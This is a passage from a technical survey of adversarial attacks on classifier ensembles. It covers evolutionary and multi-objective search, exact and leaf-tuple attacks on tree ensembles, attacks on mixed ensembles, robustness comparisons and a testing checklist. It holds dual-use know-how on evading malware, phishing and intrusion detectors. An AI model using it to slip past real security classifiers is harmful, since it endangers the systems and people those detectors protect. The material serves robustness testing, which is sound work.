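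The new crossover needs the gradient, so these results do not show how much a better way of mixing would help a gradient-free attack. On ImageNet, every attack finished within a single generation, which suggests that the attacks succeeded mostly because of the gradient steps. The query counts also leave out the backward passes. In a separate test that comes closer to isolating the population's contribution, Kim and colleagues rounded the input to six levels, which makes the gradient vanish almost everywhere. MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of images, compared with 13.5% for PGD. However, they ran PGD without the usual, simple fix for the rounding step.

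### One objective per member

A tester can treat each member's margin as a separate objective instead of combining the margins into one number. A multi-objective algorithm then compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the algorithm is designed to keep the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Bui and colleagues also gave each member its own objective, but they used gradients and aimed to fool all the members.

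Ranking by dominance alone doesn't help in the three-member example. The three margins add up to 1.5 for every input, so a candidate that is better against one member must be worse against another. No candidate dominates any other, and the winning child ranks no higher than A, B, C or D. Dominance also distinguishes between fewer candidates in larger ensembles, because a candidate is rarely at least as good as another against every member.

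MOEA/D, a widely used multi-objective algorithm, deals with this by turning the problem into many single-objective ones. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, used it for attacks on single classifiers. Each subproblem has its own weights $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1, and minimises

$$g(x) = \max_i\; \lambda_i\,\left|f_i(x) - z_i^*\right|$$

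where $f_i$ is objective $i$ and $z_i^*$ is the lowest value of that objective found so far. Parents usually come from subproblems with similar weights. A child replaces a candidate if it scores better on that candidate's subproblem.

With the members' margins as the objectives, the lowest values in the example population are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7. A is the best candidate when all the weight is on member 1, B when it is on member 2, and C when it is on member 3. The weights ½, ½ and 0 favor candidates that make members 1 and 2 wrong together. With these weights, D is best with a score of 0.25, while A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.7. The population therefore keeps all four candidates for different reasons, and the search can still succeed by either crossover or mutation. The winning child scores 0 on the last subproblem and replaces D there.

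This method needs a larger population because each majority that could decide the vote needs its own weights. An ensemble of nine members therefore requires 126 subproblems, whereas GenAttack keeps its population small to save queries. The method suits a tester who runs the ensemble locally, where only computing time limits the number of queries.

Published multi-objective attacks mostly use their objectives to balance success against the visibility of the perturbation. Suzuki and colleagues traded the classifier's confidence against the size of the change, and the number of altered pixels against the total change. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) balances class probability against visual quality. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) reduces the number of altered pixels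 and the size of the changes, and prioritizes some objectives over others. These attacks can target an ensemble through its combined output, but they do not deal with disagreement among its members.

In one design, Suzuki and colleagues made adversarial examples that survive rotation by minimising both the mean and the standard deviation of the true class's confidence over many rotated copies. A tester could compute the same two numbers over the members of an ensemble. A low spread is a sensible goal for an attack that has to fool every member, but an attack on a vote often succeeds by ignoring one member completely. In the example, the winning child has a larger spread of margins than any of the four original candidates, so an algorithm that minimised the spread would select against it.

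## Ensembles of decision trees and of mixed model types

Repaired gradient attacks work on a voting ensemble of neural networks because each member's logits still change smoothly with the input, whereas a decision tree's output changes in jumps. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is above 0.5, and the last result leads to a leaf, which holds a fixed number. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees or takes a majority vote, with each tree trained on a different random sample of the data. A boosted-tree model such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both are standard choices for tabular data.

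### Why the score is flat

Take a boosted model with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two trees. Tree 1 outputs +2 if both features are above 0.5 or neither is, and −2 if only one is. Tree 2 outputs +1 if $x_1$ is above 0.7 and −1 otherwise. The three thresholds cut the input space into six boxes, each with a single score:

| | $x_1 \le 0.5$ | $0.5 < x_1 \le 0.7$ | $x_1 > 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
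| $x_2 > 0.5$ | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_2 \le 0.5$ | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The input is (0.9, 0.6), and the model is right when the score is positive. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 moves the input into the box below, where the model is wrong. But the score is 3 everywhere in the input's box, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Listing all the boxes is impossible for larger models. For example, 20 features with ten thresholds each give $11^{20}$ boxes, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

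Estimating the gradient from queries fails for the same reason, because two nearby queries usually land in the same box. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured this on four public security datasets. Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack as the perturbation bound rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. These are the results for XGBoost:

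| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

ZOO, which estimates gradients, makes XGBoost look almost perfectly robust, but Square Attack makes moves large enough to cross thresholds and finds adversarial examples for most inputs. ZOO had the larger query budget, with 980 queries at each bound on the phishing data compared with 150 for Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower the index on that dataset.

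### Four ways to search

The main alternatives differ in the access they need and in what their results prove:

| Search | Access | Guarantee | Effect of adding trees | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | All thresholds and leaves | The smallest change, or proof that none exists within the bound | Solving time can grow exponentially | Small models, or a sample of inputs |
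| Search over neighbouring boxes | All thresholds and leaves | No single-leaf change gives a closer adversarial example | Moderate growth in the cost of each step | Large models with full access |
| Boundary attack | Labels | None on distance | Each query takes longer | Models behind an interface |
| Genetic search | Usually scores | None on distance | Each query takes longer | Complicated rules between features |

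Only exact optimisation can prove that an input is robust. The other searches can prove only that it is vulnerable.

### Exact optimisation

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the two-tree example, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ equal 1 if $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_1 \le 0.7$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$ respectively, and 0 otherwise. Tree 1 has four leaves, $a_1$ (neither feature above 0.5), $a_2$ (only $x_2$), $a_3$ (only $x_1$) and $a_4$ (both). Tree 2 has the leaves $b_1$ ($x_1 \le 0.7$) and $b_2$. A leaf variable is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The program minimises the largest change, $B$, subject to

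$$\begin{aligned}
&p_1 \le p_2, \qquad a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4 = 1, \qquad b_1+b_2 = 1\\
&a_1+a_2 = p_1, \qquad a_1+a_3 = p_3, \qquad b_1 = p_2\\
&2a_1-2a_2-2a_3+2a_4-b_1+b_2 \le 0\\
&B \ge 0.2\,p_1+0.2\,p_2, \qquad B \ge 0.1\,p_3
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines keep the answers consistent and allow one leaf per tree. The third makes the model wrong, and the fourth measures the change to each feature. The solution is $p_3 = a_3 = b_2 = 1$ with the other binary variables at 0, which gives $B = 0.1$.

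The program's size is proportional to the model's, but solving it can take exponential time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever outputs a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof converts a logic puzzle, in which several clauses must all be true, into a tree ensemble. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the sum is positive only when every clause is true. A fast method for all tree ensembles would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

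The program is often easier to solve for ordinary models. On images of the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, Kantchelian and colleagues solved it for a boosted model with 1,000 trees and a forest with 80. Both were easier to fool than every other type of model they tested, including a neural network, under all four distance measures they used. They then trained a boosted model on more than 11 million adversarial examples that changed at most 28 pixels each. After a day, the solver was still searching for the smallest change to an image that would fool this model. Running out of time does not show that a model is robust, because this one was easier to fool than the original under three of the four distance measures, although it was better at resisting changes to a few pixels.

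A tester who has chosen a bound can ask a simpler question, whether any adversarial example exists within it. If the program has no solution, none exists (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 2019). Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran this test on a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. The larger of two bounds, 0.5 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, lets a typical feature grow about fivefold. Even at that bound, the true detection rate on attack traffic was between 98.8% and 99.3% for the forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost. The rates are ranges because the solver left a few records undecided.

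These models look far more robust than those of Rajhans and Khawarev, probably in part because the attacker could change fewer features. Zaro let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features, those the sender of the traffic can influence. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed changes to every feature and did not check whether the modified inputs could occur in practice. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that many of the trees' thresholds apply to features the attacker could not change. The datasets and bounds also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

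### Moving between neighbouring boxes

The leaf-tuple attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves it closer to the original input. It describes each box-shaped region of the input space by the leaves that inputs in that box reach, one per tree. At each step, it tries replacing one leaf in the list, discards combinations that no input can reach, and moves to the box closest to the original input where the model is still wrong.

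Suppose the attack on the two-tree model starts in the top-left box. The closest point there to (0.9, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.6), a change of 0.4. Replacing tree 1's leaf moves the attack to the bottom-middle box, where the closest point is (0.7, 0.5), a change of 0.2. Replacing tree 2's leaf then moves it to (0.9, 0.5), a change of 0.1, which is the optimum.

A boundary attack that accepts only small moves towards the original would stay at (0.5, 0.6). Every misclassified input nearby has $x_1$ at or below 0.5, so none is closer to the original. The leaf-tuple attack gets past this point because it can change both features at once and jump to another box.

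Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on boosted models with features scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average largest change to any feature, with the time per input for the two methods that need full access:

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222, 0.013 s | 0.235, 0.001 s | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| MNIST | 0.014, 375 s | 0.029, 0.24 s | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
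| Covertype | 0.028, 10 min | 0.032, 0.04 s | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| HIGGS | 0.004, 52 min | 0.004, 0.04 s | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

Cube is a random search that uses the model's scores, while HopSkipJump and SignOPT are boundary attacks that use only its labels. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's average perturbation is eight times the true minimum, so a tester who relied on it could accept a model that much smaller changes can fool. The leaf-tuple attack's perturbations were at most about twice the minimum on the boosted models. It came closer on random forests, matching the exact average to three decimal places on MNIST and several other datasets.

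A simpler search changes one feature at a time. It should test values on both sides of every threshold within the bound, because testing only the two ends can miss the best value. In the two-tree model with $x_2 = 0.5$, lowering $x_1$ from 0.9 changes the score from −1 to −3 and then to 1. Against Zaro's version of this search with a bound of 0.2, both models still detected 99.7% of attack traffic, within 0.3 points of the exact results.

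### Genetic search when features depend on each other

Unlike changing a pixel in an image, changing the value in one column of a table may produce an impossible record. In LCLD, a public dataset of loans, a nonlinear formula determines the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A linear program cannot express that formula directly, but a genetic algorithm can penalise candidates that break it.

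MoEvA2, from Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, treats the model's score, the size of the change and the total violation of the rules as three objectives. It fills the first generation with exact copies of the original, which already obeys every rule, and lets mutation create the variety. These are its success rates against random forests:

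| Dataset | Ignoring the rules | Obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD, loans | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| CTU-13, network traffic | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Malware | 100% | 39.3% |
| URL, phishing | 32.1% | 31.9% |

The rules were the main obstacle on the malware data but made almost no difference on the URL data. The same search succeeded against neural networks on 97.5% of LCLD inputs and all CTU-13 inputs. The forests may be more robust, or their flat scores may give the search less guidance. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, concludes that researchers still don't know what makes a gradient-free attack effective under realistic rules.

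### Mixed ensembles

Some ensembles combine neural networks with trees. If the models vote and the networks form a majority, an attacker can ignore the trees. For example, in an ensemble of three networks and two forests, fooling all three networks is enough. With two networks and three forests, the attacker must also fool at least one forest.

When an ensemble averages the probabilities from one neural network and one tree-based model, changing the network's output can sometimes be enough to change the prediction. With two classes, if the tree-based model gives the true class a probability of $p$, the attack succeeds once it pushes the network's probability for that class below $1-p$.

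PGD runs on such an ensemble without an error if the software treats the trees' output as a constant, but the gradient describes only the networks. For example, suppose an ensemble averages the score of the two-tree model with that of a linear model whose margin is $0.5 - 2(x_2 - 0.6)$. With a bound of 0.1, PGD raises $x_2$ to 0.7, which lowers the linear margin to 0.3 and leaves the trees' score at 3. Lowering $x_2$ to 0.5 would have raised the linear margin to 0.7 but changed the trees' score to −1, and the ensemble would have misclassified the input.

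A tester who knows the thresholds can replace each one with a smooth step, such as $1/(1+e^{-(x_2-0.5)/\tau})$ for the threshold on $x_2$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the slope of the trees' score with respect to $x_2$ is 7.6 at the original input. This outweighs the linear member's slope of −2, so PGD lowers $x_2$ and the attack succeeds. A smaller $\tau$ approximates the threshold more closely but weakens the gradient, as with a softened vote. With $\tau = 0.01$, the slope is only 0.02, so PGD moves $x_2$ in the wrong direction again.

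Without the thresholds, the tester can make adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the trees. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, provide a comparison with direct genetic search, using a later version of MoEvA2. The table shows the accuracy that remained on the class the attacker wants to disguise, with the best of several neural substitutes in the last column:

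| Target | No attack | Direct genetic search | Best neural substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| LCLD, XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| URL, random forest | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% |
| URL, XGBoost | 97.4% | 16.3% | 46.6% |

Direct search was much better on the URL data, but on the LCLD forest it missed many adversarial examples that an attack using a substitute network found. The success of that attack depended heavily on the substitute. VIME, the best one, left the forest with 6.5% accuracy, while STG left it with 55.4%. These targets contain only trees, so the comparison covers only the harder part of a mixed ensemble.

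Neither approach is reliably better, so a tester should use both. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) runs a gradient attack first, then a genetic search on the inputs where the gradient attack fails. It was designed for neural networks, and Djilani and colleagues report that on them it can be up to five times faster than the genetic search alone. On a mixed ensemble, the gradient attack could use the networks and softened trees, while the genetic search queries the real ensemble. The search should include the original input in its first generation, because the gradient attack may have moved away from the trees' weak points.

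Recent defences often come with much weaker tests. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, from June 2026, proposes an ensemble whose members can be any type of model, each trained on a different subset of the features. Its evaluation used 600 synthetic rows with ten features and only one attack, Multi-Line Search, which uses labels to find where the prediction changes along chosen directions. The only outside baseline was a single support vector machine. The attack succeeded on 100% of inputs against the baseline and 32.5% against the ensemble.

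Random selection of members explains little of this difference, since the success rate was still only 35.6% without it. Removing the feature-selection step raised the rate to 51.5%. However, Multi-Line Search was designed for classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, which may not be true of an ensemble. The evaluation included no tree ensembles or genetic search, so it does not show whether the defence would withstand the attacks described here.

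## How often attacks succeed on single models and on ensembles

An attack's success rate against an ensemble means little without the rate for a single model on the same images, with the same perturbation bound and similar effort. The comparison also depends on which single model is used, since an ensemble may be more robust than its average member but not its best one. Even an ensemble that is more robust than its best member may be no more robust than one larger network that needs as much compute to run. The better-controlled studies of image classifiers mostly report robustness gains of a few percentage points.

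### Ensembles of weak members

In 2017, He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked:

- **Feature squeezing** runs one network on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.
- **Specialists+1** combines a network for all ten MNIST digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits.
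- **Three detectors** of adversarial inputs, designed separately, each check the image, and one alarm is enough to reject it.

The attacks got past all three combinations, so the comparison rests on how much the images had to change. The table gives the average change as a Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Defence and dataset | Point of comparison | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|
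| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 3.86 (fewer colours only) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.945 (fewer colours only) | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | 1.38 (one ordinary network) | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 (no detector) | 0.18 |

The second row shows feature squeezing as much easier to fool than colour reduction alone, which looks impossible. An image that gets past feature squeezing must produce nearly the same wrong prediction with and without colour reduction, so it almost always fools colour reduction alone as well. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is therefore probably too high. Measured distortion depends on the attack, as measured robust accuracy does, and this attack had no gradient to follow through colour reduction, which rounds the pixel values. It followed the gradient of the network without rounding until it happened on an image that also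 fooled the network with rounding.

The 81% increase for the specialists may also overstate the ensemble's robustness. The attack on the ensemble had to produce a randomly chosen wrong digit, while the figure for the single network apparently comes from an untargeted attack. When the target was a digit often confused with the true one, the average change was only 1.86.

Attacks transferred unevenly between the three detectors. Images made to get past the first or second detector also got past the third 96% and 92% of the time, respectively, so the third added little protection. Images made to get past the third got past the other two only 21% and 18% of the time.

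However, low transfer does not guarantee a strong ensemble. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) describes targeted attacks on five image classifiers that vote. An attack on one of them, a version of Inception v3, never made any of the other four predict the target class. An attack on all five at once still defeated the vote:

| Bound | One member, attacked alone | Vote of five, attacked together |
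|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.8% |

At the smallest bound, the attack fooled two members on more than 92% of images each. It fooled the other three on 31% to 59% of images, but fooling any one of them as well was enough for a majority. The vote's advantage over the single member fell from 15 points at a bound of 4 to two points at 8 and zero at 16. Whether the ensemble looks useful can therefore depend on which bound is tested.

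### A single network of the same cost

*Strength in Numbers*, from a team at DeepMind, controls for cost, which most studies do not. It compares a pair of networks whose probabilities are averaged with one wider network that has about as many parameters as the pair. There are also two kinds of adversarially trained pair. In one, the networks trained separately. In the other, they trained together on adversarial examples made for the pair. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255:

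| Model | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not given | not given | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 87% | 52% | 52% |

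In the first two rows, the pair of ordinary networks looks four times as robust as one network after 20 attack steps, but no more robust after 500. Yet 20 steps were almost enough for the adversarially trained models, so the same number of steps does not always test different models equally well.

With adversarial training, doubling the size of a single network by widening it added three points. Two separately trained networks did no better than the wider network, so combining them gave no benefit beyond that of the extra parameters. Training the two together added another five points.

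An ensemble of four networks trained together had 52% robust accuracy after 20 attack steps, the same as the pair. A stronger attack on the members' logits lowered this to 49.7%. The separately trained single network, at 44%, is a fairer comparison for the ensemble than its own members, which kept accuracies of only 23.7% to 43.9% when attacked individually. The members had never learned to classify on their own, and one of them was right on only 49% of clean images.

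### Voting among robust models

In 2020, Devvrit and colleagues combined already robust CIFAR-10 models from three kinds of adversarial training: the standard method based on PGD, and two variants with different loss functions, TRADES and MART. Individually, the models had robust accuracies of 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86% under AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of about 0.03.

The table compares summing the logits with voting. For the sums, the attack was AutoAttack. For the votes, it was AutoAttack aimed at the weakest member that was still correct, the strongest attack they found:

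| Three members | Best member alone | Summed logits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, TRADES, TRADES | 54.08% | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| MART, MART, MART | 54.86% | 55.7% | not given |
| TRADES, TRADES, standard | 54.08% | not given | 56.03% |
| TRADES, MART, standard | 54.86% | 51.9% | 57.32% |

Summing the logits of three TRADES models gained 2.3 points, but doing the same with the mixed trio lost almost three, because the standard model shifted the sum (see the first section). Voting with the mixed trio did about 2.5 points better than MART alone.

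Diversity can make up for a weaker member. Replacing one of three TRADES models with the standard model, which is seven points less robust, raised the robust accuracy of the vote from 54.9% to 56.03%. Devvrit and colleagues attribute this to the different loss functions. The average cosine between the perturbations that PGD found was 0.485 for two TRADES models and 0.2 for a TRADES model and a standard one.

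They then tested all 35 possible trios from a pool of seven defences. The best trio reached 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. With that member removed from the pool, the best trio reached 59.2%, 4.3 points above the best remaining single model. These scores may be slightly too high because they come from the same test used to select the best trios.

Attacking every trio takes a lot of computation, so they also tried a shortcut. They made adversarial examples for each of the seven models individually and counted how many of these examples each trio still classified correctly. Ranking the trios by this count put roughly three out of four pairs of trios in the right order, and the best trio was always in the top three.

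None of these experiments includes a single network three times as large. In *Strength in Numbers*, doubling the size of one network added three points, about as much as voting added for the mixed group of three. Voting may therefore be no better than using the same computing power for one larger model.

### Different attacks on the same vote

The same study shows how far the result depends on the attack. The table gives the robust accuracy of three voting ensembles:

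| Attack | Three TRADES | Two TRADES, one standard | TRADES, MART, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, using labels only | 62.6% | 61.6% | 62.57% |
| AutoAttack on the summed logits | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
| Margin attack on every pair of members | 58.28% | 58.83% | 60.59% |
| FAB on the weakest correct member | 56.62% | 57.54% | 59.03% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest correct member | 54.9% | 56.03% | 57.32% |

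The "AutoAttack" here consists only of two versions of PGD, with extra restarts. To save time, Devvrit and colleagues left out the gradient-free Square Attack and FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. They had found that these two attacks added only one adversarial example on a sample of 1,000 images.

RayS beat the gradient attack on the mixed trio's summed logits, but it did almost four points worse than that attack on the three TRADES models. Whether a gradient-free search looks better than a gradient attack can therefore depend on how well the summed logits represent the vote. AutoAttack on the weakest member beat RayS on all three ensembles by five to eight points.

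Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS on only about 2,500 images, so its results have a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish RayS's result on the mixed trio from those of the two versions of AutoAttack, but too large to rank the three ensembles by their RayS results.

Testing with a weak attack also overstates how much diversity helps. The mixed trio is 6.4 points more robust than three TRADES models under the attack on the sum, but only 2.4 points more robust under the strongest attack.

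### When voting beats averaging

Yu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about voting. In their adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles, voting was 4 to 5 points less robust than averaging the same members' logits.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The members of a DVERGE ensemble are all trained the same way, and when Devvrit and colleagues combined the three TRADES models, which also share a training method, voting again did worse, by 1.5 points. Voting did better when the training methods differed, even if the members were about equally robust. With five defences within 0.7 points of one another, the best vote reached 59.17% and the best sum they tried reached 57.9%.

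The pattern may depend on how members' confidence relates to their correctness. *Strength in Numbers* suggests, without testing it, that members are more confident on the images they classify robustly. Averaging would then favour the members that are right, while voting would ignore their confidence. In the mixed trio of Devvrit and colleagues, the attack had often fooled the confident member, so ignoring confidence helped.

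### The effect of more members

In theory, adding members can make an ensemble much harder to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves this for a vote among models that perform about equally well but rely on different logic. If an attack fools the members independently, its chance of fooling the vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. In the first section's example, where each member fails with probability 0.3, the chance falls from 22% with three members to 2.6% with 21.

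However, the theorem applies to adversarial examples made for one model, so it does not cover attacks designed to fool several ensemble members at once with the same perturbation.

Ravikumar and colleagues found that robustness rose as they enlarged a voting ensemble from two members to five, on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01. But the larger ensembles were also more varied. The first three members were ResNet-18 networks, most with coarsely rounded inputs, and the fourth and fifth were VGG networks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

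The three-member ensemble from the third section was only 1.30 times as robust as its best member, which reduces its input to one bit. Even that gain may partly come from the ensemble's better accuracy on clean images, since one-bit ResNet-18 networks classify only 78% of them correctly, compared with 93% for ordinary ones.

Yu and colleagues kept the architecture and the training method fixed. Without adversarial training, bigger DVERGE ensembles were much more robust. With adversarial training, they were less robust. The table is for ensembles that average probabilities, under the strongest version of MORA:

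| Members | Ordinary DVERGE, bound 0.01: clean, attacked | Adversarially trained DVERGE, bound 0.03: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.99%, 25.26% | 83.78%, 42.65% |
| 5 | 92.38%, 39.50% | 86.09%, 40.75% |
| 8 | 91.65%, 55.57% | 86.69%, 39.35% |

Yu and colleagues report the reversal as a surprise and don't explain it. One possible reason is that each DVERGE member trains against the weaknesses of all the others, so in a larger ensemble it trains on a wider range of altered images. That should help a network that gets no other adversarial training but may add little for one that does. Accuracy on clean images rose as robustness fell, so the larger ensembles may also have traded robustness for accuracy.

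Robust accuracy declined as ensembles grew under all three combination rules. With voting, it fell from 38.24% with three members to 34.03% with eight. When measured with plain PGD, the same decline was 18 points, from 55.35% to 37.16%, because plain PGD overestimated robust accuracy most for the smallest ensemble.

### Recent results

Newer training methods have raised the robustness of ensembles, but the papers do not always show that an ensemble was necessary. *Learning from Peers* (2025) compares its method, CEAT, with six others. CEAT gives extra weight to training images on which the other members disagree. Each ensemble in the table averages the probabilities of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031:

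| Training method | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The paper gives no result for a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag had measured 45.7% under PGD for one adversarially trained ResNet-20 at almost the same bound. The two papers trained and attacked their models differently, but the figures suggest that three networks trained with ADP, GAL or TRS are about as robust as one network trained with standard adversarial training.

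CEAT's lead over FASTEN is 7.8 percentage points under PGD but only 4.0 under AutoAttack. Much of the PGD lead does not come from the new weighting. Without any of CEAT's additions, members trained on adversarial examples made for the whole ensemble still reached 56.36% under PGD, well above FASTEN. *Strength in Numbers* likewise found that training the members together matters more than combining them afterwards. Adding a fourth ResNet-20 raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.75% to about 53%.

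A weak member can matter more in other kinds of system. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combines several vision encoders, which turn an image into features that a language model can use. In every configuration, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system, whereas Devvrit and colleagues improved a voting ensemble by adding a weaker member. This difference may arise because encoders contribute features rather than votes, so the others cannot outvote a weak one.

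Results on tabular data are less favourable to ensembles. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, from September 2026, reports that some single models did better than the ensembles. Transferred attacks succeeded 60% of the time against hard voting, 55% against soft voting, and 52% against an ensemble that learned how to combine its members.

*CARE* (2024) also compares single models and ensembles on security data. In one test on network traffic, a transfer attack succeeded about 60% of the time against an ensemble of tree models, a mixed ensemble and XGBoost, but less than 10% of the time against a neural network and an ensemble of neural networks. The type of model therefore mattered more than whether the defender had combined several, although XGBoost, which counts as a single model here, is itself built from many trees.

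These low rates are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. *CARE* also tests attacks that adjust the mix of substitute models or attack methods to the target. The adjusted transfer attack had an average success rate above 50% across the five targets. In a separate experiment, the best mix of methods found was seven parts JSMA, a gradient attack, to three parts ZOO, which estimates the gradient from queries. This mix succeeded 99.5% of the time.

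### The missing comparison for evolutionary attacks

None of these studies shows how much harder an ensemble is to fool with an evolutionary attack than its member networks. Measuring that would require running the same attack, with the same number of queries, on each network individually and on the ensemble. No published comparison of this kind has been found.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic ran targeted attacks with one evolutionary algorithm against ten ImageNet networks, one at a time, using 100 starting images. The attacks succeeded in 96.8% of the 1,000 tests and took an average of 2,712 generations and 16 minutes. The thesis also examines whether images made for one network fool the others, but it does not cover an attack on the ten networks combined.

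Other results only partly fill this gap. The "ensemble" result of Alzantot and colleagues concerns a single network. The genetic searches in the previous section attacked true ensembles, random forests and XGBoost, but the comparison was with neural networks rather than individual trees.

The closest hint for neural networks comes from RayS, which sees only labels but is not an evolutionary algorithm. Under RayS, Chen and Gu measured a robust accuracy of 57.3% for a single TRADES model, and Devvrit and colleagues measured 62.6% for a vote of three, a difference of about five points. Under the strongest gradient attacks, one TRADES model and the vote of three differed by only 0.8 points. A vote may therefore hinder a label-only search more than it hinders an attacker with full access. But the two studies used different TRADES models and may have used different query limits.

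Comparing evolutionary attacks across papers is even less reliable, because an attack's settings can change the results more than using an ensemble typically does. Nesmachnow and Toutouh attacked one digit classifier with two fitness functions, and 24% of the 1.5 million generated images were successful attacks with the first function and 35% with the second. Results also varied by digit, with 3, 4 and 5 each producing more than 50,000 successful attacks and 6 and 9 each producing fewer than 15,000.

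A direct comparison would also have to define equal effort. One query to a five-member ensemble runs five networks, so 10,000 queries to it take as much computing as 50,000 queries to one member. The number of queries is the right measure for an attacker who pays for each one, but computing time may be fairer for a tester who runs the members locally. With equal computing time, the attack on the ensemble would get only a fifth as many queries as the attack on one member.

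## Judging whether an ensemble has been tested properly

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, so judging a test means asking how much further a better attack could lower it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, three of them ensembles. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet stronger attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences. The stronger attacks required no new techniques, so the original testers had mostly misused existing ones.

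### An order of work

A tester can work through an ensemble as follows:

1. Write down the aggregation rule, the perturbation bound, what the attacker can see and what counts as a success.
2. Attack each member alone, and try the resulting inputs on the whole ensemble.
3. Attack the ensemble with a gradient repaired to suit its aggregation rule, and add steps and restarts until the result stops changing.
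4. Run a gradient-free attack on the ensemble's real output as a check.
5. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.
6. Save the successful inputs and check them with separate code.

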